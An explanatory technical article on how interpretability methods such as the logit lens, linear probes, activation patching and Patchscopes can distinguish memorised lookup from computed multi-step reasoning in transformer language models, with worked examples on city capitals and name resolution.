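# Telling memorised lookup from computed reasoning in transformer language models

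## Lookup and computation inside a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good model answers "Austin", which it could reach in two ways that look the same from the outside. Its weights may hold an association that links "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin", or the model may first determine that Dallas is in Texas and then use Texas to find Austin.

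A *lookup* produces a stored output when a particular input pattern appears, with no intermediate result that other inputs also use. A *computed answer* goes through intermediate results that other inputs also use, and replacing one changes the answer predictably. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might first identify the state as Texas. The difference shows up on new questions, because a stored answer covers only its own question. Several methods from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might tell the two apart, but judging them requires a rough understanding of how a transformer works.

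### Tokens, hidden states and layers

A transformer works on tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. A common word is usually one token, while rare words and most full names take several. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 numbers, and each of the model's 48 layers changes it slightly. The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called a *hidden state*. Nearly all the methods described below read a hidden state or replace one.

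Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at every position it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there. The feed-forward part (also MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

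$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the same states once attention has made its contribution. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Because every part adds to what is already there, a hidden state in layer 20 equals the original token vector plus everything that twenty layers have written on top, and old information can survive for a long time.

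The feed-forward part processes each position separately, so anything that depends on two tokens together has to pass through attention first. "York" means one thing after "New" and another after "Duke of". The feed-forward part at "York" can respond to this difference only after attention has brought in information from the earlier tokens, which is why the first layers matter so much for names.

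At the end the model multiplies the last hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and researchers who go looking for stored facts usually start there. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the description on which much later work builds. Leaving out constants, a feed-forward layer computes

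$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming hidden state and $f$ is a simple function that, in the classic version, sets negative numbers to zero. Each row $k_i$ of the matrix $K$ acts as a key, and the corresponding row $v_i$ of $V$ is its value. The better $x$ matches a key, the larger the coefficient on its value. The layer adds up all the values in proportion to their coefficients, so it resembles a dictionary that returns a blend of many entries at once.

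Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 stretches of training text that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for common features. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow. One key in the first layer, for example, responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards the patterns were more often semantic, such as a key in the last layer that responded to passages about television shows. Only one student annotated each key, and looking only at the 25 strongest examples shows little about what a key does when it responds weakly.

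The evidence for the values was more mixed. Geva and colleagues passed each value through the model's output step and checked whether its top token matched the word that came next in the key's strongest training example. The match rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. So a small share of cells do look like table entries that map a pattern to the next word.

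Usually, though, no single cell determines a layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its cells. In 60% of the remaining cases the predicted word was a very common one such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the input had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual cells may "cache" very common patterns.

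The key-value view is still current. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer in the same terms and compares its cells with the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to decompose hidden states. But calling a layer a key-value memory doesn't show that it is retrieving something memorised, because every feed-forward layer has this form, whether the model is finishing a proverb or adding two numbers. The formula is the same whether a key matches an exact word, a topic, or an intermediate result written by an earlier layer.

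Feed-forward layers are a likely place for a transformer to store table entries. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) describes feed-forward layers that a Stanford group constructed to hold a given list of facts. For some choices of token vectors, storing $F$ facts took on the order of $F \log F$ bits, which is the theoretical minimum. The number of bits per fact rises only slowly as the list grows, so counting entries is a fair way to compare the storage that two routes need.

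### Three operations that share the name "recall"

The simplest kind of recall is reproducing a fixed passage. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two tokens by raising the score of "Prize". The circuit is triggered by an *N-gram*, a sequence of N consecutive tokens (here two), and uses no information about Alfred Nobel or peace.

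Resolving a multi-token name is a different task because it produces a hidden state, not necessarily a word. It has two parts that are easy to confuse. *Detokenization* combines several tokens into one representation of the word they spell, as when a rare surname is split into three tokens. *Entity resolution* identifies the particular person, place or thing that a name refers to. For example, "Michael" and "Jordan" are both ordinary words, and neither alone identifies the basketball player. The process can take several layers. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) found traces of Great Britain and the Great Depression at the last token of "Alexander the Great" in layers before the king appeared.

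After a model identifies what a name refers to, it can retrieve a fact about it, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. An experiment can easily cover both steps without separating them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. The team narrowed the recall down to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons, but these layers carried out both steps, from the tokens of the name to the sport, and the team could not fully explain how.

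It attributes that failure to the nature of pure memorisation, where earlier examples don't help with new ones beyond showing the base rates of the answers. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help predict Donovan Mitchell's team. Such a task has no general features that could serve as intermediate results, so there are none to find inside the network. Many real tasks are instead what the team calls "memorisation with rules of thumb", such as forming English plurals, where adding an "s" usually works but the plural of "child" has to be memorised separately. Matching cities to states is similar, since "Oklahoma City" contains the name of its state but the larger Kansas City is in Missouri.

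### One question, two routes

Suppose a model can name the state capital for each of 1,000 cities spread across the 50 US states. A direct table from city to capital needs 1,000 entries. A two-step route needs 1,000 entries from city to state and 50 from state to capital, or 1,050 in all. The direct table is smaller if we count only what is needed for this one kind of question.

That changes as soon as the model has to answer other questions about the state. Suppose there are five: its capital, its governor, its largest city, its bird and the year it joined the union. The direct tables now need 5,000 entries. The two-step route keeps its 1,000 city-to-state entries and adds five tables of 50, for a total of 1,250. In general, with $n$ cities, $s$ states and $q$ questions, the direct tables need $qn$ entries and the two-step route needs $n + qs$. Here, the two-step route already needs fewer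 entries with two questions, 1,100 compared with 2,000.

The saving in storage favours the second route during training but does not guarantee that a model will learn it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports experiments in which transformers trained from scratch on symbolic puzzles first formed a memorising circuit, then gradually replaced it with a more efficient, generalising one. The replacement came faster when the training data had a higher ratio of combined facts to single ones. The survey also collects much evidence of *shortcuts*, direct associations between question and answer that bypass the intermediate result. Web pages often mention Dallas and Austin together, so a model could plausibly store a direct association between the two cities and still go through the state for a small town in Nebraska. It could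 also have both routes for the same city.

The two routes give identical answers for the 1,000 known cities, so even a perfect score on questions about those cities cannot show which route the model uses.

Each step of the "computed" route in this example is itself a lookup. A model can't work out from the word "Dallas" that the city is in Texas, or from Texas that the capital is Austin. The route as a whole is still computation, because Texas is an intermediate result that about twenty cities and five questions share.

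The Google DeepMind team goes further, arguing that one can describe a neuron exactly on any finite set of inputs by listing its output for each input, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. That list is a lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of such tables. This description is equally exact for a network that generalises well, so the answer to whether a model uses lookup is trivially yes unless one specifies the level of description. A usable claim names the input, the output and the intermediate result. For example, an experiment can refute the claim that a particular model forms a representation of the state in getting from the tokens of a city's name to the name of the state's capital.

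### Four tests, and why none is enough

The example yields four ways in which the routes should differ.

A direct entry depends only on a fixed local string. If "the city of the Kennedy assassination" replaces "Dallas", the entry for "Dallas" no longer matches, but the two-step route can still succeed because it needs only a phrase that leads to Texas. An answer that fails when one token changes, and that doesn't depend on the rest of the text, is evidence for lookup. But a model may well compute an answer that depends only on a short fixed string, as when it adds the numbers in "17 + 25 =". A stored response can also persist after a paraphrase, because the looser keys that Geva and colleagues found in upper layers respond to topics.

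The two-step route has an intermediate result that an experimenter can swap. If the experimenter replaces Texas with California inside the model, the answer should change from Austin to Sacramento. However, it is hard to establish what the swap moved. A vector taken from a question about Fresno may carry California, but it may instead carry the finished answer, or Fresno itself, in which case a direct lookup table would also produce Sacramento. If the same vector yields Los Angeles when inserted into a question about the state's largest city, it did not simply contain "Sacramento". Taking the vector from a text that mentions California but no city addresses the possibility that it carries Fresno.

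Testing a model on unseen combinations is closest to ordinary machine-learning practice. For example, the training data could state that an invented town, Varnholt, is in Texas, but never mention it together with Austin. A direct table would have no entry for Varnholt, while the two-step route from town to state to capital would still give the right answer. However, researchers can rarely inspect all of a large model's training data, and a correct answer could always be a lucky guess. Success on Varnholt also doesn't prove that the model takes the same route for Dallas. Failure is ambiguous too, because a model may complete only the first step. Pan and colleagues cite work on Llama 2 models that reliably recalled the linking entity but often failed to apply it in the second step.

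Finally, the routes differ in which parts they share between inputs. Damaging the entry from Texas to Austin would stop the model from naming the capital for some twenty cities, whereas damaging a direct entry would affect only one. Sharing alone proves little, however, because two unrelated table entries may well have cells in common when 10% to 50% of 4,096 cells are active for a typical input, as in the model that Geva and colleagues studied. Components that handle English grammar, or that favour city names as answers, are also used for every question regardless of the route.

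Because the tests fail for different reasons, combining them gives much stronger evidence than any one alone. If an experimenter can swap a representation of Texas, and that representation works for several questions and is also used for Varnholt, the results would be hard to explain with a direct table.

This list omits the layer at which something appears, although many papers report it, because either route can sit almost anywhere in the stack. A direct entry keyed on a long name has to wait until attention has assembled the name, so it may well fire later than the first step of a computed answer about a one-token city. If the model takes the two-step route, Texas should appear in an earlier layer than Austin, but this constrains only their relative order. The depth at which a result becomes visible also depends on the method used to detect it, since some methods hardly work in the first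 layers.

### Reading hidden states: the logit lens and the linear probe

A *readout* is any method that translates a hidden state into tokens, labels or a description. Patchscopes is a family of readouts that insert the state into a different prompt and let a model continue from there. It is usually compared with two older families.

The *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

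$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

The result is a probability for every token, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. In the city example, one would look for a middle layer where "Texas" ranks high and "Austin" does not yet. Finding such a layer would show that the hidden state contains something the output step would turn into "Texas", but not that later layers use Texas to reach Austin, because a mere association between Dallas and Texas would give the same result.

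A negative result from the logit lens supports very few conclusions because, as nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors between layers and carry out exactly the same computation, yet the lens would produce nonsense. The lens also fails in practice. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) found that it failed to elicit plausible predictions from BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, $W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, and trains it to match the model's final output. That target is poorly suited to finding intermediate steps because it rewards the lens for producing "Austin" even where the hidden state represents Texas. Barez and colleagues report evidence that the tuned lens does skip over intermediate steps more than the logit lens.

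A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, weights a hidden state by its average influence on later outputs. It is better at showing intermediate steps, but Barez and colleagues put its useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth, with only noise in earlier layers. All three lenses also yield single tokens, so a top result of "New" doesn't show whether the hidden state represents New York or New Jersey.

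A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from hidden states:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

One could collect the hidden states at the end of each city name, label each with the state the city is in, fit $W$ and $b$ on some of the cities and test on the rest. If accuracy on the held-out cities is high, a linear function can recover a city's state from the vectors. Low accuracy shows only that this probe failed with this amount of data, since the vectors may still encode the state in a form that a linear function cannot recover.

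High accuracy is the larger problem, because a probe has parameters of its own and can learn a task that the model never performs. Suppose the hidden states of the 1,000 cities are linearly independent, which is possible in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Then some matrix $W$ maps each of them to any chosen label, even a random one, and the probe itself stores the answers. Testing on held-out cities guards against this, but not against a confusion between states and capitals. These correspond one to one, so predicting "Austin" is the same task as predicting "Texas" with the labels renamed. A capital probe will therefore score as well as a state probe even if the model has determined only the state.

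*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check on the probe's capacity to memorise. A *control task* gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The representation cannot contain these labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The paper tested this on probes that predict a word's grammatical category from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

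They also compared ELMo's first and second layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Their explanation is that the probe relied on word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer. This is a serious concern for any comparison of early and late layers, since early hidden states are closest to the bare tokens.

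*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. A control task always gives "love" the same label, though the word can be a noun or a verb in English, and the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. The objection is reasonable as a point about linguistics, but the same property makes control tasks useful for measuring how much a probe can memorise.

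The control has to fit the particular crutch, however. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover an answer when patched in, and there the danger is that a probe merely reads off a state's position in the text. One of its controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. (The measure is the area under the ROC curve, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

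Even a selective probe shows only that information is available. A hidden state may carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

### Changing hidden states: activation patching and ablation

*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another run to see how the output changes. For example, a researcher asks the model for the capital of the state containing Fresno and saves its hidden states. The researcher then asks the same question about Dallas, overwrites one hidden state with the saved one, lets the later layers run, and compares the scores of "Sacramento" and "Austin". Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the model carries the difference between the two prompts. Patching can also target smaller parts, such as the output of one attention head.

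A positive result means that the replaced vector carries a difference between the two prompts that affects the output. The experiment cannot identify the parts of the model that handle what the prompts share, which here includes being in English and asking for a capital.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of patching also matters. Inserting a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while the reverse tests whether the original state was *necessary*. In their "Nobel Peace" circuit, with random words as the broken prompt, the sufficiency test finds only the neuron that produces "Prize". Restoring the attention head alone does not restore the answer, because the neuron also depends on "Peace". The necessity test finds the head, the neuron and both words.

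An unchanged output therefore doesn't prove that the relevant information is elsewhere, though *PatchLens* (2026), which presents the technique to non-experts, gives this common reading. In the Nobel circuit, the head carries relevant information, but patching it alone changes nothing. Redundancy causes the opposite problem, because breaking one of two components has no effect if the other can do the same job. Real models have backup attention heads that compensate when others fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect.

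*Ablation* disables a component to see which abilities suffer, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. It is convenient because it needs no second prompt, but its results are less specific. A component whose loss destroys the answer about Dallas may have held the state, or the fact that the text is a question or is in English. Zeros can also give the later layers inputs that never occur in normal operation. A positive result therefore shows only that the component matters for something in the task, though it is stronger evidence when other abilities stay intact. The pattern of damage is more informative than its size. If all the Texan cities fail together while the Californian ones survive, the component probably serves the step from Texas onwards.

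Researchers can aim ablation at a single piece of information by combining it with a probe. In amnesic probing they take the direction $w$ along which the probe reads the property and remove it from the hidden state:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If the model stops answering "Austin" after the direction representing Texas is removed, that direction probably mattered, provided that nothing else was removed with it. If the model still answers "Austin", it may have stored a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or it may have a second representation of Texas elsewhere in the network.

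## How Patchscopes reads hidden states, and what it shows about names

Patchscopes uses the replacement step of activation patching to read hidden states. The experimenter words the receiving prompt so that a model will describe the inserted state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google Research and Tel Aviv University introduced the method in 2024, partly to study early layers, where the logit lens mostly fails.

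### Moving a hidden state into another prompt

An experimenter first picks the hidden state to inspect, which takes a source prompt $S$, a model $M$ to process it, a token position $i$ and a layer $\ell$. Five more choices determine how to read it: a target prompt $T$, a target position $i^*$, a target model $M^*$, a target layer $\ell^*$ and a mapping function $f$ that can adjust the vector on the way. The target model, or *verbalizer*, may be the inspected model itself. The procedure has four steps:

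1. Run $M$ on $S$ and save the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$.
2. Apply $f$ to the saved state. In most of the experiments $f$ is the identity function, which changes nothing.
3. Run $M^*$ on $T$ up to layer $\ell^*$ and overwrite the hidden state at position $i^*$ with the result.
4. Run the remaining layers and let $M^*$ generate text.

In symbols, the third step is

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

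Ghandeharioun and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a source text that begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret". Their target prompt is "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", which a model normally continues by repeating whatever replaces the question mark. When they insert the layer 4 hidden state of "It" at the question mark, the model generates "Patchscopes". This suggests that by layer 4, the hidden state of "It" already contains enough information from the previous sentence to identify what the pronoun refers to.

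The target run has no access to the source text, so its output must come from the inserted vector, the wording of the target prompt or the verbalizer's own weights. This isolation is the method's main strength. Its main weakness is that the layers after $\ell^*$ keep computing and can add information that the vector never contained. Ghandeharioun and colleagues state explicitly that a successful reading shows only that the verbalizer can get the information *from* the state, not that the state stores it.

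### The logit lens as a special case

Patchscopes is the logit lens when the source and target models are the same, $f$ is the identity and the target layer is the last one. No layers run after the replacement, so the model only applies its output step to the inserted vector. The target prompt has no effect because no later attention can mix it with that vector. If $f$ is a learned correction, the same set-up gives the tuned lens. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is also a case of Patchscopes, in which the target prompt is a noisy copy of the source prompt.

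Patching a hidden state into an earlier target layer lets the layers after it process the state before the output step, and they can decode vectors that the output step alone cannot. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this on four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, using the repetition prompt to predict each model's next token from its intermediate states. From layer 10 upwards, the Patchscope beat both lenses in all four models, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, every method did badly, and the repetition prompt was no better than the logit lens. These layers combine the tokens of a name, so studying names required a different prompt.

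### Extracting attributes, and a comparison with probes

A target prompt can also be used to extract a particular fact. To test whether the country's largest city can be extracted from a model's state for "United States", Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted the hidden state at "States" in place of "x" in "The largest city in x". They ran such tests on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and compared the results with linear probes trained on the same hidden states. The comparison covered 1,453 examples across twelve kinds of fact, and GPT-J could produce the correct fact for every example when prompted normally.

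Averaged over source layers, the Patchscope was significantly more accurate than the probe on six of the twelve tasks, although it used no training data. It identified a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe, and a country's currency 51.0% of the time, compared with 17.7%. The probe was significantly better on one task, naming the broader category of an object (65.6% against 54.8%), and the other five differences were not significant. The Patchscope did best in the early layers, and nearly all the cases where it trailed the probe were in late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late hidden states have shifted towards predicting the next token, which makes facts about the subject harder to extract.

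The scoring rule favoured the Patchscope. For each source layer, the probe had one answer, while the Patchscope counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer. GPT-J has 28 layers, so the Patchscope had 28 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of being right by luck, at least one would succeed 76% of the time. The real attempts all start from the same vector and are far from independent, so the true advantage is smaller, but it could well matter when there are few possible answers, such as whether a substance is a solid, a liquid or a gas.

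Luck probably doesn't explain the result on chief executives, but the probe had a different handicap there because it can only choose among labels from its training examples. Most companies have their own chief executive, so the right label for a held-out company was usually missing. In a supplementary result on capital cities, the probe scored 0% and the Patchscope 61.6%. Almost every country has its own capital, so the probe was almost bound to score about that. These gaps show the value of an open vocabulary, but not that the hidden states contain something a linear probe would miss.

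They also don't show that the state for France contains "Paris". It may contain only France, and GPT-J can then go from France to Paris in the layers after the insertion, as it would for the ordinary word. This is a serious limitation when looking for an intermediate result. If an experimenter takes a hidden state from "Dallas", inserts it into "The state that contains x" and gets "Texas", the original run may never have reached Texas, because the verbalizer can infer Texas from Dallas. The readings also depend on phrasing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a slight rewording could cut performance on one task, matching foods to countries, by as much as 60%.

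### Describing a name layer by layer

For names, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a target prompt that elicits a general description rather than a particular fact. It lists three subjects with short descriptions: Syria as a country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio as an American actor, and Samsung as a South Korean electronics company. It ends with a bare "x", whose hidden state is replaced with one from the source prompt. A model that follows the pattern will then describe whatever the inserted state represents. The source prompt was just the name. They took the hidden state of its last token and inserted it at the same layer in the target prompt.

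The best-known result comes from Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. The name was "Diana, Princess of Wales", so the inspected token was "Wales".

| Layer | Generated description, in paraphrase | Interpretation by Ghandeharioun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title of reigning queens and queens consort | Princess of Wales, unspecific |
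| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | Princess of Wales, unspecific |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates, her marriage to Charles and her charity work | Diana, Princess of Wales |

The descriptions appear to incorporate the words of the name from last to first. However, the right-hand column records human judgements, which are not always obvious. For example, the description at layer 4 fits "queen" better than "Princess of Wales".

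Other names followed a similar course, and "Paris Hilton" shows detokenization happening before entity resolution. Vicuna splits "Hilton" into pieces, and at layer 1 the output for the last piece, "ton", described a type of pasta. From layer 2 it described the hotel company, so the pieces had formed a word by then. It did not describe the socialite until layer 5. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, the output for "Titanic" was "cloud" at layer 1, which extended the final "c", and described the ship at layer 2. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) used a different method, activation patching, and also found that word pieces are joined very early, at layer 1 of Llama 2 7B.

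Some of the first descriptions are not very informative. At layer 1, "Will Smith" became the Smithsonian in Vicuna and the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in Pythia, "Queen Victoria" became Victoria's Secret, and "Dwayne Johnson" became Johnson & Johnson. In each case the verbalizer extended the last word into a familiar phrase and described that, which it could do because "x" is at the end of the target prompt. The Smithsonian description can therefore be explained without assuming that Vicuna represents the Smithsonian before it represents the actor. A simple control would be to type "Smith" in place of "x" and insert no hidden state. If the output still describes the Smithsonian, the layer 1 description reflects what the verbalizer does with an ordinary surname.

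### Four hundred names, and the letter x

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how general the pattern was on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. They generated a description of each subject from the first ten layers of Vicuna and scored it against a short description from Wikipedia with RougeL. This measure finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between, and scores how much of each text that series covers.

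The scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Two other measures of similarity gave much the same curves. But word overlap is a weak test of whether a model has identified someone, since "American actor" would score the same for Will Smith as for any other American actor with a similar entry. The rise could partly reflect the verbalizer getting the category right.

Scores were far lower for rare subjects than for popular ones, as expected if resolving a name depends on a stored entry that the model lacks for obscure people. But Vicuna produced both the hidden states and the descriptions of them, so it may have resolved an obscure name correctly and then been unable to describe the person.

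The fall after layer 5 probably has more to do with the method than with the model. When a state is inserted at layer 7, the position of "x" still holds the representation of a letter in layers 1 to 6. The first generated token comes straight from the inserted state, but each later token passes through the model from the bottom and attends to the letter in those lower layers. A later target layer leaves the letter in more layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination and offer it as a possible cause of the decline. Their examples are consistent with this explanation. For "Paris Hilton", the output from layer 7 onwards described a placeholder or a variable, and the same happened for "Dwayne Johnson" at layer 8. If they are right, the falling scores don't show that the model loses information about a name after layer 5. "Queen Victoria" remained readable through layer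 10.

One remedy is to insert every state near the bottom of the target model. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, did this for the Diana example and others, inserting states into the first layer and having a language model grade the descriptions. They concluded that a 40-layer model typically resolves names below layer 20, which is much less precise than the peak at layer 5. Since they changed both the target layer and the grading, it is hard to tell which made the difference. The remedy also has a drawback, because the early layers process a state inserted at layer 1 a second time, and the experiment is supposed to time those layers' work.

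### From "readable at layer 6" to "resolved at layer 6"

The success at layer 6 in the Diana table shows that Vicuna's later layers could produce a description of Diana from that one vector, in a prompt that never mentions her. It doesn't show that Diana had been identified by layer 6, because 34 layers still follow. The vector may already represent the person, or it may hold "Diana" and "Princess of Wales" side by side, with the identification happening in later layers. Her dates and her charity work could come entirely from those layers.

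The verbalizer might also produce Diana's description from a state that conveyed only "Princess of Wales", since she is surely among the most written-about women to have held the title. Running the same test on "Princess of Wales" alone, or on "Catherine, Princess of Wales", would show how much the first word contributes. "Paris Hilton" is stronger evidence that the first word is used, because the verbalizer described hotels when given only "Hilton". Its description of the socialite at layer 5 therefore probably depends on information from "Paris".

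The failures at layers 1 to 5 support even less, because information about Diana could be present in a form that the verbalizer does not turn into words, or a stronger signal, such as the country, could dominate the output. Attention in layer 1 can already reach back from "Wales" to "Diana", so the architecture does not force the model to combine the tokens one at a time.

Two results show this problem in practice. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted hidden states from Vicuna 7B into the larger Vicuna 13B, the descriptions generally scored higher than when the 7B model read its own states. The source states were the same, so the 7B model's lower scores did not mean there was nothing more to read in them, although the larger model may also simply write better descriptions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives clearer evidence. It studied activation oracles, which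 are verbalizers trained to answer questions about inserted states. Some fine-tuned oracles failed to name a concept even though linear probes could still detect it inside the oracle.

The layer at which a name becomes readable therefore doesn't firmly bound when the model resolves it. The model could resolve the name earlier, in a form that this verbalizer doesn't express, or later, if the verbalizer completes the resolution itself. Lucky guesses aside, enough information to identify the name must have reached the last token by the layer at which it becomes readable. For Diana, this had happened by layer 6.

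This more modest claim has held up reasonably well in other models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used much the same description prompt on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, mainly to study multi-step questions. The subject's name first became readable at about layers 4 to 6 on average. They warn that output from shallow layers can be random and still mention common entities such as countries. This casts some doubt on the first rows of the Diana table, where the output is a country and so is the prompt's first example. However, their averages for the subject's name barely changed when they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question.

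In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used two-option questions instead of free descriptions. They inserted the hidden state of a name into a question, such as whether it refers to San Diego or San Francisco, and had Llama 2 13B answer A or B. Over about 7,800 entities, accuracy peaked at roughly 74% for states from layer 4, where chance is 50%. This agrees with the early peak in Vicuna. They also trained linear probes to identify the entity without a verbalizer, and those did best at around layers 6 to 8 of Llama 2 7B. These layers are harder to compare with the Diana result because the model read each sentence twice and the probes used the second mention, when the whole sentence was already available as context.

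### Stored names or composed names

Even a perfectly accurate readout of the Diana sequence would not show whether the model uses lookup. Suppose Vicuna stores three separate entries, which map "Wales" to the country, "Princess of Wales" to the title and the full name to the person. As attention brings in more of the preceding words, a longer entry matches and its output outweighs that of the shorter one. The readout would then move from country to title to person through a series of lookups, none of which uses the result of another.

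Alternatively, Vicuna could combine representations of Wales and of royal titles in general, then use the resulting title with "Diana" to find the person. The country and the title would be intermediate results that Vicuna could also use for "Prince of Wales" or "Princess of Monaco". The final step might still be a lookup, as with Texas and Austin, but the process as a whole would be computed. The readout would show the same three stages in the same order.

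A Patchscope may not distinguish whole-name lookup from composition, even when the name is an unfamiliar combination such as "Princess of Nebraska". No stored entry should exist for this name, so a model that relies on whole-name entries should get only as far as the US state, while a model that composes titles should arrive at some kind of royalty. But the Patchscope could give the royal answer in both cases, because the verbalizer might compose the title after the insertion. Telling the two apart requires replacing the supposed intermediate result in the original run and checking whether later results change as predicted.

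The Diana table has still been used as evidence about retrieval. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites it to motivate Engram, a model component with an explicit lookup table, and argues that ordinary transformers waste several early layers on rebuilding what amounts to a static table. The 2024 experiments do suggest that, in the models tested, the last token of a familiar name takes several layers to gather the information that later layers need to describe what the name refers to. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as retrieval of stored entries, but the same readings are equally compatible with composition.

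## Controlled tests of what Patchscopes descriptions reveal

When Vicuna described Diana's marriage and charity work, the information could have come from the inserted hidden state or from the verbalizer's own weights, because both models in that experiment were Vicuna and had learned the same things about her. Telling the two sources apart requires questions that only one of the models can answer. Millicent Li and colleagues designed such questions for *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They call information privileged if one can get it only by looking inside a model.

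The tests covered both Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about hidden states. LIT also receives the hidden states of every token in the source text, while a Patchscope receives only one hidden state.

### Answering from the text alone

The simplest control is to leave out the hidden states. Li and colleagues did this for six of the twelve kinds of fact used in the original comparison with probes, such as a country's currency and an athlete's sport. They gave the verbalizer the source text and the question as ordinary text, and compared its accuracy with that of the two readouts.

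| Model (inspected and verbalizer) | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

On average, neither readout beat a model that only read the text. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a readout revealed anything about the inspected model's processing.

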